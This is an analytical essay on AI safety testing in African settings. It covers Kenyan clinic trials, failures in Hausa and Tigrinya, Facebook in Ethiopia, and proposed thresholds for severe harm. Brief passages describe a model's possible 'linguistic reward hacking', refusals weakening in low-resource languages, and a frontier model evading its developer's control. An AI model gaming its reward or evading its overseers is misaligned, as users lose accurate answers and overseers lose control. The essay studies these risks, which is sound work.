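The planned uses go beyond anything in the Nairobi trials. GeekWire lists patient intake, triage (deciding who needs care first), referrals, follow-up and medical information in local languages. AI Consult commented on a decision that a trained officer had already begun to make, whereas a triage tool can affect whether a patient sees an officer at all. Rwanda's main language, Kinyarwanda, is also not among AfriGuard's ten languages or the nine for which Anthropic published Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

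The partners have announced how many clinics they want to reach, but they do not appear to have published a plan for counting harms. Such a plan would specify which events clinics must report, who outside the programme reviews them, and what would make the partners stop. They may well have a private one. A regulator could require them to publish it, but regulators do not always consider these tools their responsibility. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

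Suppose each clinic sees 10,000 patients a year, well under half of Penda's average. The full programme would cover 10 million visits annually. A serious harm at 1 in 1,600 visits, which the Nairobi trial could not rule out, would affect more than 6,000 people a year. The programme's size could also make such harms much easier to find, because it would reach Mateen's figure of 139,000 patients in less than a week. If the partners chose at random which clinics received the tools first, and recorded deaths and hospital admissions in all of them, within months they could probably answer the question that the trial was too small to settle. They would need somewhat more patients than Mateen's figure, since patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

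### Whether staff catch the errors

Benchmarks test a model without the person who might catch its mistakes. In the Nairobi trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but it attributed no serious harm to the tool. Officers probably ignored or corrected some of the bad advice, and some of it may have been too minor to hurt anyone.

The officers also ignored a lot of good advice. They followed the red alerts fully in only about 20% of the reviewed cases and not at all in 23%. The panel rated 92% of the alerts mostly or entirely sound, and considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified. A human check is therefore less selective than it sounds, because someone who dismisses most alerts will avoid many of the AI's errors without recognising them.

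When Penda first introduced the alerts in the 2025 study, officers with the tool left at least one red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers who could not see the warnings. The rate fell to 20% after Penda appointed colleagues to coach them and showed each officer how they compared with others. Officers with the tool also spent longer on each patient, typically 16 minutes instead of 13. Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour, so three more minutes for each would be hard to find on a busy day. In the later trial, officers typically spent 11 minutes on each patient with or without the tool, which suggests the extra time is avoidable.

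Technical faults can keep clinicians from seeing an AI system's advice. Early in the 2025 study, responses slowed as more officers used the tool at once, and red alerts did not appear reliably. During this period, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model had repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw the alerts. A patient with chest pain also died in the comparison group, where similar warnings from the model were hidden by design. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. Penda later cut the average response time to under three seconds.

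Few clinics or schools could respond like this. Penda has had electronic records since 2017 and has its own technical and quality teams. In Sierra Leone, the project placed a monitor in each of the 12 schools for the whole trial to charge the devices and fix faults, so its results show what Gemini can do when someone maintains the equipment. A rural clinic may have one nurse, an unreliable connection and frequent power cuts. If the connection fails, she won't get the AI's warning. If forty people are waiting, she may accept whatever the AI suggests, with no doctor there to overrule it, as there was in Nigeria. A trial in such clinics would need to record outages and unread alerts along with patients' health, so that researchers could tell whether the AI gave bad advice or the nurse never saw its good advice.

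## Documented harms and disputed reports

The trials in clinics and schools compared large groups of people, so they could estimate how common an outcome was. A case report describes a single failure. It can prove that such a failure is possible, which may be reason enough to test for it, but it is little evidence of how often the failure happens. Several well-known African cases also involve older kinds of AI than the chatbots that safety researchers now test. The sources cited for two others don't support them.

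### Poisons mistaken for food in Hausa

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that runs on fairly small GPUs, and people competed in a public contest to find its flaws. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) describes testing it in Hausa through the official website. When asked about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, a local name for an insecticide, the model replied that the word meant moringa leaves and praised them. When asked about the benefits of *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison containing aluminium phosphide, it mistook the poison for a kind of locust and began listing what 100 grams contain.

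Inuwa-Dutse concludes that the model assumed the poisons were safe to eat. The published answers suggest a simpler mistake: the model couldn't identify the words and guessed. It also called moringa *kuka*, the Hausa word for baobab. A reader who knows *fiya-fiya* would probably notice that the answer was about something else. In a survey of 61 people, 98% recognised the two products as toxic, and the rest did not know them. The danger is greater for someone who doesn't know the product, such as a child. Inuwa-Dutse does not report that anyone was harmed.

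Both questions also presupposed that the product had benefits. In a similar test, Inuwa-Dutse asked when farmers should plant spaghetti and *alkaki*, a local cake, and the model recommended planting dates in May and June. Language models sometimes accept false premises in English too. Without answers to the same questions in English, nobody can tell how much of the problem was due to Hausa.

Inuwa-Dutse's explanation is "linguistic reward hacking". Reward hacking normally means that a model has learned to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Inuwa-Dutse thinks the model had learned to favor fluent Hausa over accuracy, and reports that phrases such as *mun gode* ("thank you") made it less careful. But the study doesn't compare the same questions with and without these phrases, and a user of the website cannot see how OpenAI trained the model, so the explanation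 is a guess.

Inuwa-Dutse describes the failures as fully consistent across runs but doesn't give the number of runs. Five failures in five runs would still be compatible with a failure rate as low as 55%, since at that rate all five runs would fail about 5% of the time.

Tests that use harmful requests would not have caught the mistake, because asking about a product's health benefits is harmless. Translating more English tests into Hausa might not help either, since a translator who sees "rat poison" could choose a general term instead of the name people use in the market. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* acknowledges that its translated Hausa data may underrepresent local harms for this reason. A year later, the same model scored very low on AfriGuard for language quality in African languages. A developer who saw that score should not have trusted the model's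 health advice in Hausa, even without knowing which words it would get wrong.

A more direct test would ask neutral questions in Hausa and English about 300 pesticides, medicines and plants, using their local names. If the model made no dangerous mistakes, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of about 1% for the true rate of such mistakes on similar products. A few traders and pharmacists in Kano could probably supply most of the names in a day.

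### Mistranslated medicines in Tigrinya

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains a more widely quoted example involving Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient had received intravenous insecticides. It also rendered smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes.

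The panel took the example from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prepared test sentences from existing medical datasets, ran them through a publicly available translation system in Amharic and Tigrinya, and classified the errors. The insecticide sentence is a test result, and nothing in the panel's account suggests that a patient received it. Such an error could be life-threatening, as the panel says, but nobody has documented an injury from this one.

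The story lost some of these details as it spread. The panel's passage opens with the performance of generative AI, so a reader could easily assume that a chatbot made the mistake. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) repeats the example without naming the language or the kind of system, both of which a reader would need to check whether the problem still exists.

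Nigatu and colleagues found that errors were most common when a sentence contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figurative language, or when the two languages ordered words differently. They also found that neither rewording the original sentence nor translating it through a related language first reduced the clinical risk when the translation system was poor. A hospital with a poor system would therefore need a better one or a human translator, because writing simpler English would not be enough.

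It is unclear how often medical errors like these occur. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* evaluates Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and a smaller system called Lesan on passages from 806 articles. Wrong words and missing words were the most common errors. But the articles were about culture, business, politics, science and technology, so the results do not give an error rate for medical instructions. Newer language models may also translate Tigrinya much better than those systems did.

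Ordinary translation scores can hide a dangerous mistake. The antibiotics sentence has six words in English, and replacing the last one with "insecticides" leaves five of them correct, or 83%. A harmless mistake in another word would produce the same score. A test of medical translation therefore needs a reviewer who can judge what would happen if someone acted on the translation.

Researchers sometimes do without such a reviewer by translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original. This would catch "insecticides" but miss a translation that kept the English word "antibiotics", which would come back unchanged even if the patient didn't understand it. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) addresses this by checking whether high scores in low-resource languages come from leftover English terms. It also cites an earlier study in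 which ChatGPT and Google Translate matched professional translators on Spanish and Portuguese hospital discharge instructions but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

Orembo argues that safety evaluations of frontier models rarely reveal such failures because they seldom include the relevant languages. The criticism is fair, but adding Tigrinya to a test of harmful requests would not be enough, because such a test checks whether a model refuses, not whether it confuses two nouns. A specialised translation test revealed the failure.

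The United Nations panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that gives them clinical support through translation to and from Kinyarwanda. But a health worker who sees only the Kinyarwanda may have no way of knowing if the translation changed the original advice.

### Accounts posting about Ghana's election

The Ghanaian case involved deliberate misuse. OpenAI described it in a February 2025 report on abuse of its models, which Segun and colleagues summarise. The company banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had generated short comments and long articles to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. The organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts, presumably to make them look popular.

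The summary shows an attempt to mislead people but gives no evidence that it changed any votes. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know how many real voters saw the posts and whether their views changed compared with those of similar people who didn't see them. Few election studies anywhere have been able to measure both.

A safety test would probably have missed this too. Campaign workers can legitimately ask a chatbot for a paragraph praising their candidate. The deception is in posting it under someone else's name, which the user doesn't have to tell the chatbot. OpenAI was well placed to detect the pattern because it could see what the same accounts had requested over time. A Ghanaian researcher looking at the finished comments would have struggled to prove that ChatGPT wrote them, though she could have checked whether the organisation had an office or any members.

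OpenAI could ban the accounts because the group used its servers. The United Nations panel points out that companies that release open-weight models cannot monitor their use or intervene. If a group ran gpt-oss-20b on its own computer, OpenAI would have no record of the group's activity, so detection would depend on social media companies, journalists and election observers.

### Facebook during the Tigray war

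The most serious harms in these cases involve Facebook during Ethiopia's war in Tigray, from 2020 to 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent company, used automated classifiers to find hate speech and a ranking algorithm to decide which posts people saw first. The harms were not failures of a chatbot or any other system that generates text.

Crystal (2023), in *Facebook, Telegram, and the Ongoing Struggle Against Online Hate Speech*, reports that by October 2020 Meta had hired more speakers of Amharic and Oromo and developed automated detection in both languages. A leak later revealed that, as of December, problems with those classifiers and a shortage of staff had left the company "largely blind to problems on [its] site". JURIST's *Amnesty International report finds Meta contributed to human rights abuses* (2023) cites US senator Mark Warner as saying that Facebook lacked automated systems for the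 two languages, whereas Crystal's account is that the systems existed but worked badly. A company can therefore truthfully list Amharic as a supported language even if its filter misses much of the abuse.

By late 2021, Meta could monitor four of the 85 languages spoken in Ethiopia, which may have left up to a quarter of the population uncovered. In June 2022, the human rights organisation Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements containing hate speech that Facebook had previously removed as violations. Facebook approved all 12. If its checks had caught even 22% of such advertisements, the chance of all 12 getting through would have been about 5%. The test was simple and needed no access to Facebook's software.

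Facebook's published figures made its moderation look more effective than its internal estimates did. The company said it found over 97% of the content it acted on before any user reported it. Its own researchers estimated in 2021 that it removed less than 5% of hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true because the first covers only content Facebook acted on. If Facebook removed 50 out of 1,000 hateful posts and found 49 of those itself, it could report a success rate of 98% while 950 posts stayed online.

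The best-known victim is Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. Digital Rights Monitor reports that in 2021 Facebook users published his name, photograph, workplace and home address and falsely accused him of supporting the Tigray People's Liberation Front. A group of men then murdered him at his house. Amnesty International's *Ethiopia* (October 2023) concludes that Meta's failures contributed to his death.

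The evidence that Facebook left dangerous posts online is very strong. It is harder to show that the ranking algorithm helped cause a particular killing, because the posts might have reached the killers through friends or another app. Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, has argued that the algorithm reflects users' own choices. The International Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn't) Have to Do with Ethiopia's Ethnic Violence* (2023) calls for much greater effort from Meta but recognises that its task is difficult. Only about 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook, though non-users could still hear about what was posted there.

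Amare's son was among those who sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The claimants want more moderators, better working conditions for them, changes to the ranking algorithm and about $1.6 billion for victims. In April 2023 the court allowed them to serve Meta in California, and in April 2025 it ruled that it had the power to hear the case. The court does not seem to have issued a final judgment since. If the case goes to trial, the claimants may obtain internal records that could help settle how much the ranking mattered.

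### Workers who read disturbing text

Building safety systems can also harm the people who do it. In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and suicide. Sama's workers in Nairobi took home less than $2 an hour. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter that could detect such text and keep it from ChatGPT's users.

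Four workers told TIME that the job had left them mentally scarred and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that its workers could have individual and group counselling. Interviews with four people out of a few dozen are good evidence that some workers suffered, but they can't show how common the distress was.

Testers judge a filter by how much toxic text it catches and how much harmless text it blocks. Neither measure shows whether the people who labelled its examples were harmed. Recording that harm would mean asking about the workers' exposure to toxic text, their pay and their health, and a buyer could require this in its contract.

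The Nairobi case raises a problem for expanding safety tests in African languages, because more accurate tests need more native speakers to read harmful requests and answers, which exposes more people to disturbing text. AfriGuard's annotators had to read such requests even though a model wrote them. A team can reduce the burden by having people check only a sample and limiting how long each person works on the worst material. Good pay and counselling would raise the cost above the $5 an hour assumed in the earlier worked example.

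### Disputed claims about Kenya and Tigray

Segun and colleagues write that "AI-altered audio clips and social media bots" spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. They cite the BBC's *Kenya elections 2022*, a fact-check of claims about the candidates that doesn't mention AI, bots or ethnic tension. It describes a fake post in the name of a German university, a forged certificate and a video from a rally for Raila Odinga. Someone had replaced the crowd's chants in the video with the name of his rival, William Ruto, which ordinary editing software can do.

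Other sources support parts of the claim. SWP's *Disinformation and misinformation during Kenya's 2022 election*, a brief from a German policy institute, discusses evidence of fake accounts, artificial hashtags and well-paid influencers. The Star's *Kenya Elections 2022* (2022) debunks a doctored video in which Barack Obama seemed to endorse Ruto. The political scientist Nic Cheeseman told the Taipei Times (2022) that the disinformation was quite similar to that of 2017 and included "negative ethnic stereotyping". Organised deception clearly took place, but none of these accounts attributes it to AI-altered audio. The similarity to 2017 that Cheeseman describes makes it unlikely that new AI tools played a large part.

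The agenda also states that "deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech" worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war, citing Crystal. Her article contains no examples of either. She describes people, including a well-known pro-government activist, who wrote hateful posts themselves, and AI systems that failed to detect them. For the conflict's lasting effects, the agenda also cites the BBC's *Facebook's algorithms 'supercharged' hate speech in Ethiopia's Tigray conflict*. That article reports Amnesty's accusations about how Facebook spread such posts. Segun and colleagues may have confused AI that ranks or filters content with AI that creates it. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly say that Meta's moderation failed to flag hate speech during the war.

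There may have been deepfakes in Kenya or Ethiopia even though the citations don't support the claims. The threat has also grown since then. The United Nations panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. But the Kenyan and Ethiopian claims should not count as evidence of the threat unless better sources turn up.

The mistake could also lead people to fund the wrong remedy. Better detection of synthetic video might have helped if deepfakes had inflamed the Tigray war, but it would not have caught a written post in Amharic calling for neighbours' deaths. Catching and removing that post required moderators who could read it, a working classifier, and a company willing to act quickly.

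### Who found the failures

Standard tests of harmful requests would have missed most of these cases, though for different reasons.

| Case | Who documented it | Harm established | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons in Hausa | A researcher at a British university | Dangerous wrong answers | Questions using local product names |
| Medicines in Tigrinya | Translation researchers | Dangerous wrong translations | Medical translation tests with expert readers |
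| Ghana's election | OpenAI | An attempt to deceive voters | Monitoring of accounts |
| Facebook in Ethiopia | Local groups, Facebook staff and human rights organisations | Hate speech left online; Meta's part in a killing is before a court | Tests of the filters on posts in local languages |
| Data workers in Nairobi | Workers and a journalist | Distress among some workers | Checks on working conditions |

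Researchers and organisations outside Africa published much of this evidence. Inuwa-Dutse works at the University of Huddersfield, in England, and Global Witness is headquartered in London. This counts against the claim that only researchers based in Africa would notice such failures. Finding the Hausa and Tigrinya errors required someone who knew the language, but that person could work anywhere.

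The table shows who published the evidence, but they weren't always the first to notice the harm. A nurse in northern Ethiopia who spots a bad translation may warn her colleagues and never write a paper. Orembo argues that civil society groups often encounter harms long before they appear in formal reporting systems. Events in Ethiopia support her view. According to African Arguments, the digital activist Berhan Taye had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2018, three years before the leak made headlines. *Overselling AI*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, recounts the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's description of leaders with hundreds of thousands of followers giving clear instructions for violence.

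Facebook's staff also warned in March 2021 that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities, and that existing measures were "not enough". After the attack on the US Capitol that January, the company had made emergency changes to its algorithms to limit inflammatory posts. Crystal reports that it did not do the same for Ethiopia. Facebook already had enough evidence to know that people were in danger, although more local researchers might have produced earlier or better evidence.

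## Risk models built from African conditions

Case reports describe past harms, but testers also need to anticipate future ones. They usually base their threat models on the hospitals, power grids and governments of rich countries. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) explains how to base them on African conditions instead. Five of the nine authors, including Sienka Dounia, belong to the ILINA Program. The paper is an argument about what to test and contains no experiments or estimates of how likely any particular harm is.

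### The portability gap

The portability gap is the difference between the setting testers had in mind and the setting where people use the system. Ireri and colleagues trace it to two mistakes. Testers may examine a model's answers without considering the people and institutions around it, or assume that a tool that was safe in one place will be safe in another.

Health care conditions in sub-Saharan Africa can differ widely from those assumed in AI safety tests. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers necessary for universal care. If a test assumes that a clinician will read all of an AI system's advice on a working screen, its results may not hold in many of these facilities.

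Ireri and colleagues also worry about failures that spread from one service to another. A power cut at a hospital can harm patients directly, and it can also stop the water pumps and cut off the phones that nearby clinics use to ask for help. Services in rich countries also depend on each other, but they usually have more backup.

The paper accepts that no set of tests can cover every combination of language, equipment and user. The number of people affected is a better reason to include African conditions than the added coverage. Hundreds of millions of people live in these conditions, so failures there would affect more people than failures in most of the untested combinations. The paper quotes a question about how confident testers could be if they had explored only 0.001% of the possibilities, but doubling coverage that low would still leave 99.998% untested.

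### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Ireri and colleagues divide a risk into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, such as someone who wants to misuse a model. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, such as a disease-monitoring system that misses new cases. Exposure is how much people and systems come into contact with the hazard. The same hazard can therefore do much more harm in one country than in another.

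Ireri and colleagues' main example is the WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. Malaria was the same hazard everywhere, but African countries had weaker health services, and many of their people lived in malarial areas far from any clinic. According to Ireri and colleagues, the campaign concentrated on the hazard, used much the same strategy around the world, and failed in Africa.

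The history supports their criticism of the strategy. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the campaign's planners believed they already had all the knowledge they needed and tried to prevent local changes to the central plan. They relied on spraying houses with insecticide and dropped older methods such as draining the marshes where mosquitoes bred. They also preferred newly trained staff to experienced malaria specialists, who tended to adapt the plan to local conditions. Critics had objected from the start that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa.

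But the campaign never fully reached tropical Africa. *The Global Health System* says it excluded much of sub-Saharan Africa from the outset. In January 1957, WHO's regional director referred to Africa's "temporary exclusion" from the plans, according to *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa*. WHO later added a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, and supported pilot projects there. The example is therefore better evidence that planners left out the hardest places than that a standard method failed there. AI companies, by contrast, offer their models in African countries whether or not anyone has tested them there.

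Sri Lanka may be a closer parallel. It was a model for training malaria specialists, but its monitoring system did not respond to four years of clear deterioration before an epidemic in 1968 and 1969. An AI tool that does well in its first trial could likewise get worse without anyone noticing.

### How much harm counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues limit their framework to severe risks from frontier models. A harm qualifies if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. In their discussion they also accept hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks, but they leave this out of their final definition.

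They chose the numbers after looking at political violence in four African countries. Côte d'Ivoire's crisis after its 2010 election clearly qualifies, with at least 3,000 deaths in five months. Burundi's 2015 crisis, with an estimated 700 to 1,000 deaths in a year, would qualify only if hundreds of those deaths occurred within a few weeks.

The economic threshold is the more original proposal. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so a purely economic disaster confined to Kenya could hardly cause that much damage. An attack that shut down mobile payments for weeks could ruin thousands of businesses there and still fall far below the threshold.

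California's law on frontier AI has a much lower threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The table compares the economic thresholds alongside rounded GDP figures for the United States and Rwanda.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
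|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.003% | 0.7% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.03% | 6% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% | 154% |
| Rwanda | $14 billion | $700 million | 7% | 1,400% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 122% | 24,000% |

For Kenya, California's thresholds for deaths and economic losses are both lower than those of Ireri and colleagues. Their economic threshold, 5% of GDP, is lower than California's only in countries with a GDP below $20 billion, such as Rwanda. In the United States, it would be so high that a $200 billion loss would no longer count. Developers could avoid this by using either 5% of GDP or a fixed sum, whichever is lower.

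To illustrate their case, Ireri and colleagues compare a $200 billion loss with the foreign currency reserves of Kenya (about $10 billion) and Britain (about $175 billion). This is a rough guide at best, because governments do not normally pay for all the damage in a disaster, least of all from those reserves. But Kenya would clearly find it much harder than Britain to borrow and rebuild.

The threshold for deaths doesn't depend on a country's size. One can defend this by arguing that every life counts equally, while a dollar matters more to a poorer person. But if the purpose is to identify harms that overwhelm a country, 900 deaths over several months in São Tomé and Príncipe, which has fewer than 250,000 people, should probably count too.

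California's lower numbers do not make its definition broader overall. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

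A model that gives bad medical advice does none of these, however many patients it harms. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It counts property damage but not losses such as the wages people lose while a payment system is down.

Developers' own definitions have changed. Ireri and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which set a threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives no number and refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A disaster confined to Kenya might not meet that description even if it killed thousands.

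OpenAI now uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts California's numbers to meet its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework keeps the higher ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying it on 1 September.

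OpenAI deliberately set the threshold high to give the most severe risks enough attention, and says its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. This defence is reasonable. A lower threshold would not necessarily lead to new tests, since existing ones may already pick up losses too small to count as severe. It would matter most for harms that nobody has included in a threat model because they seem too small to people in San Francisco.

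### What the definition excludes

A harm must meet two conditions besides size. The first, which Ireri and colleagues call amplification, is that the harm would not reach the threshold without frontier AI. They borrow this from the "but-for" test in law, which asks whether the damage would have happened without a particular cause. The second is suddenness, meaning that the harm breaks sharply with what came before.

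The but-for test keeps researchers from blaming AI for every disaster in which someone used a chatbot. But it produces odd results when applied to a threshold. Suppose 900 people would die in a conflict without AI, and AI-written incitement raises the number to 1,100. If the threshold is 1,000 deaths, the case qualifies because the conflict would not have reached it without AI. Now suppose 2,000 people would die in a worse conflict without AI, and AI adds 3,000 deaths. This case doesn't qualify because the number of deaths would have passed 1,000 anyway, even though AI caused 15 times as many deaths as in the first conflict.

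This would exclude some countries in conflict, which Ireri and colleagues single out as especially vulnerable. Counting only the additional deaths would solve the problem. California's law avoids it by requiring only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm.

The suddenness criterion excludes slow harms. Ireri and colleagues would treat 1,000 deaths over a decade, for example, as a social effect of AI that needs other methods. They reason that a country can usually cope better with gradual damage. This is often true of financial damage, but a slow harm may also continue for years because nobody notices it.

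A large clinic programme might or might not qualify. On the earlier worst-case estimate, the plan for 1,000 clinics could seriously harm more than 6,000 patients a year. That is enough people to meet the threshold, but it comes to about one patient per clinic every two months, so no clinic would see a sudden change. Ireri and colleagues expect most AI harms to build up over months, so they would need to specify how sharp a change has to be.

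### From one wrong diagnosis to an outbreak

Ireri and colleagues describe most of the parts of a pathway but do not follow a single one from beginning to end. Suppose a rural clinic uses an AI assistant to decide which patients need urgent care. A man arrives with a fever and vomiting, the early symptoms of a dangerous viral disease, but the assistant classifies his illness as malaria.

A clinical officer is supposed to review the assistant's decisions. She covers two clinics and is at the other one that day, and the internet is down, so she doesn't see the case. The man goes home with malaria tablets and infects his family. Some of them come to the same clinic and infect a nurse, which leaves the clinic even shorter of staff.

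The officer's absence does not explain how this could become a disaster. Suppose the assistant misclassifies 5% of dangerous cases, and the officer catches 60% of those mistakes when she can see them. Then 2% of dangerous cases go undetected. If she is absent or offline for 40% of visits, the figure rises to 3.2%. Even if she were never available, it would be 5%.

The problem is bigger when many clinics make the same mistake. Suppose ten clinics each see one early case, and a clinician at each has a 30% chance of recognising the disease. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten rely on one AI assistant that also has a 30% chance but gives every clinic the same answer, the chance that all ten miss it rises to 70%. If all ten miss it, the district health office would see what looks like an ordinary malaria season. If infections double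 every week, a three-week delay means eight times as many infections.

These numbers are invented, and real cases would differ enough that one model would not always produce the same result. The comparison also assumes that clinicians can recognise the disease without help. In a clinic where none can, the assistant may improve the chance of detection. To apply the but-for test, researchers would need to know how often similar clinics without the assistant miss such cases.

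Testing the model alone might reveal the wrong diagnosis, but not the officer's absence or the same error repeated across clinics. The Nairobi trials would not have revealed these problems either, since an officer saw every patient. Testers could run the assistant through simulated visits in which the connection fails and nobody answers its alerts, then count how many clinics in a district would miss the same disease.

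Ireri and colleagues recommend designs that stay safe without constant human supervision. For example, the assistant could refer every patient with certain symptoms if no officer responds within 30 minutes. But unnecessary referrals could fill a hospital that is already short of beds.

### Methods for finding other pathways

The paper recommends several ways to find such pathways, depending on the obstacles researchers face. Those with little money can start with similar past events, such as a power grid failure, and adjust for what AI would change. This method works badly for dangers with no precedent.

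Ireri and colleagues suggest imagining several possible futures for places where few people are online, and tracing how AI could affect people who never use it. For example, AI-written incitement might reach a village by radio or text message. For countries with weak institutions, they favour a method from safety engineering that maps who is supposed to control each part of a system and what happens when that control fails. This method suits the clinic example because the patient could receive the wrong treatment even if every component worked as designed.

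When technical expertise is scarce, they propose that Western AI specialists estimate what a model can do and African health officials or conflict analysts estimate what would happen if someone used that ability locally. This is practical, but it could leave the technical decisions abroad. Dounia's own work shows that some African researchers can contribute to both kinds of estimate.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than the paper suggests. The paper estimates that a project using 50 million output tokens from a leading commercial model could cost $6,000 a month, but at the quoted price of $10 per million tokens, the total is $500. The higher figure may assume a dozen runs or be an annual cost.

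### Does Africa create its own forms of misalignment?

So far, AI has made an existing danger worse. Ireri and colleagues also ask whether African conditions could create new kinds of misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something other than what people intend. They conclude that Africa can expose such failures but does not create any of its own. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers train models by adjusting them to improve a score, and the mathematics is the same in Lagos as in London. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the score anywhere.
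2. Models in Africa have the same basic designs as models elsewhere. They are therefore equally prone to learn a wrong goal that happened to match the right one during training.
3. African data differ from the data that dominate training, but all human data are samples from one underlying distribution, because people share the same basic needs and abilities. A mismatch between training and use can reveal a hidden failure, but this can happen anywhere.
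4. Further training on African data changes which behaviour a model learns. It does not add a new way for learning to go wrong.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is plausible, since training on different examples still uses the same methods. The third is more doubtful.

Statisticians can combine data from any two groups into a single distribution, *p*(*x*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*x*), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each group's share of the total. The formula works however different the groups are, so it is not evidence that they are similar. Groups with the same needs can also face different risks. People everywhere need medicine and money, but a Kenyan who sends money by phone and a German who uses a bank face different frauds.

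Training data are also far from a random sample of humanity because they contain so little text in African languages. Suppose a group supplies 0.1% of a model's training examples, and the model's error rate for that group rises from 10% to 90%. The overall error rate would rise by only 0.08 percentage points, so training would do little to correct the problem and developers might not notice it.

It is also unclear whose intentions a model should follow. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a webinar at the University of Cape Town, warns against assuming an abstract "humanity", because what is safe for some people may not be safe for others. A model advising a family about inheritance could do exactly what its American developer wants and still ignore what the family considers fair. More African data might help the model predict the family's view, but someone would still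 have to decide whether the model should follow it.

The conclusion that no form of misalignment is uniquely African holds despite these objections, partly because it is a modest one. People disagree about values everywhere, and mismatches between training and use occur everywhere, so no form of misalignment is uniquely Californian either. The available experiments also fit this argument, since safeguards weaken in low-resource languages on other continents too.

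Some model failures can interest researchers everywhere but still need local testing to find. If a model's refusals break down only when someone mixes Swahili and Sheng, the explanation may be relevant to other languages, but a tester who never writes in Sheng won't discover the failure. The harm a failure causes may also depend on local conditions. Ireri and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone design a toxic agent because its safety training did not carry over to every language. Releasing that agent would probably kill more people where hospitals are already overcrowded.

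If they are right, the field does not need a separate African theory of misalignment, though African conditions could expose common failures earlier. An alignment researcher in Nairobi would have a special reason to study African data only if she thought it would reveal something other data would not.

### Harms that depend on institutions

Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa, thinks the field gives too much weight to what models can do. She separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use a system on people who may be unable to challenge it. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in these ways.

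Most of Orembo's examples would not meet Ireri and colleagues' definition, because they are gradual and need not involve frontier models. She calls them "slow violence" and considers them existential for the people affected. This stretches the word "existential", which usually refers to humanity's survival, but losing a welfare payment can threaten a family's survival.

She also argues that many safety rules assume working courts, reliable electricity, independent journalists and regulators with real powers. A public report about a risky system helps only if someone can act on it. California's law, for instance, requires developers to publish a list of the languages a new model supports, but not the languages in which they tested its safety. A Kenyan regulator who reads the list might not have the staff to find out more.

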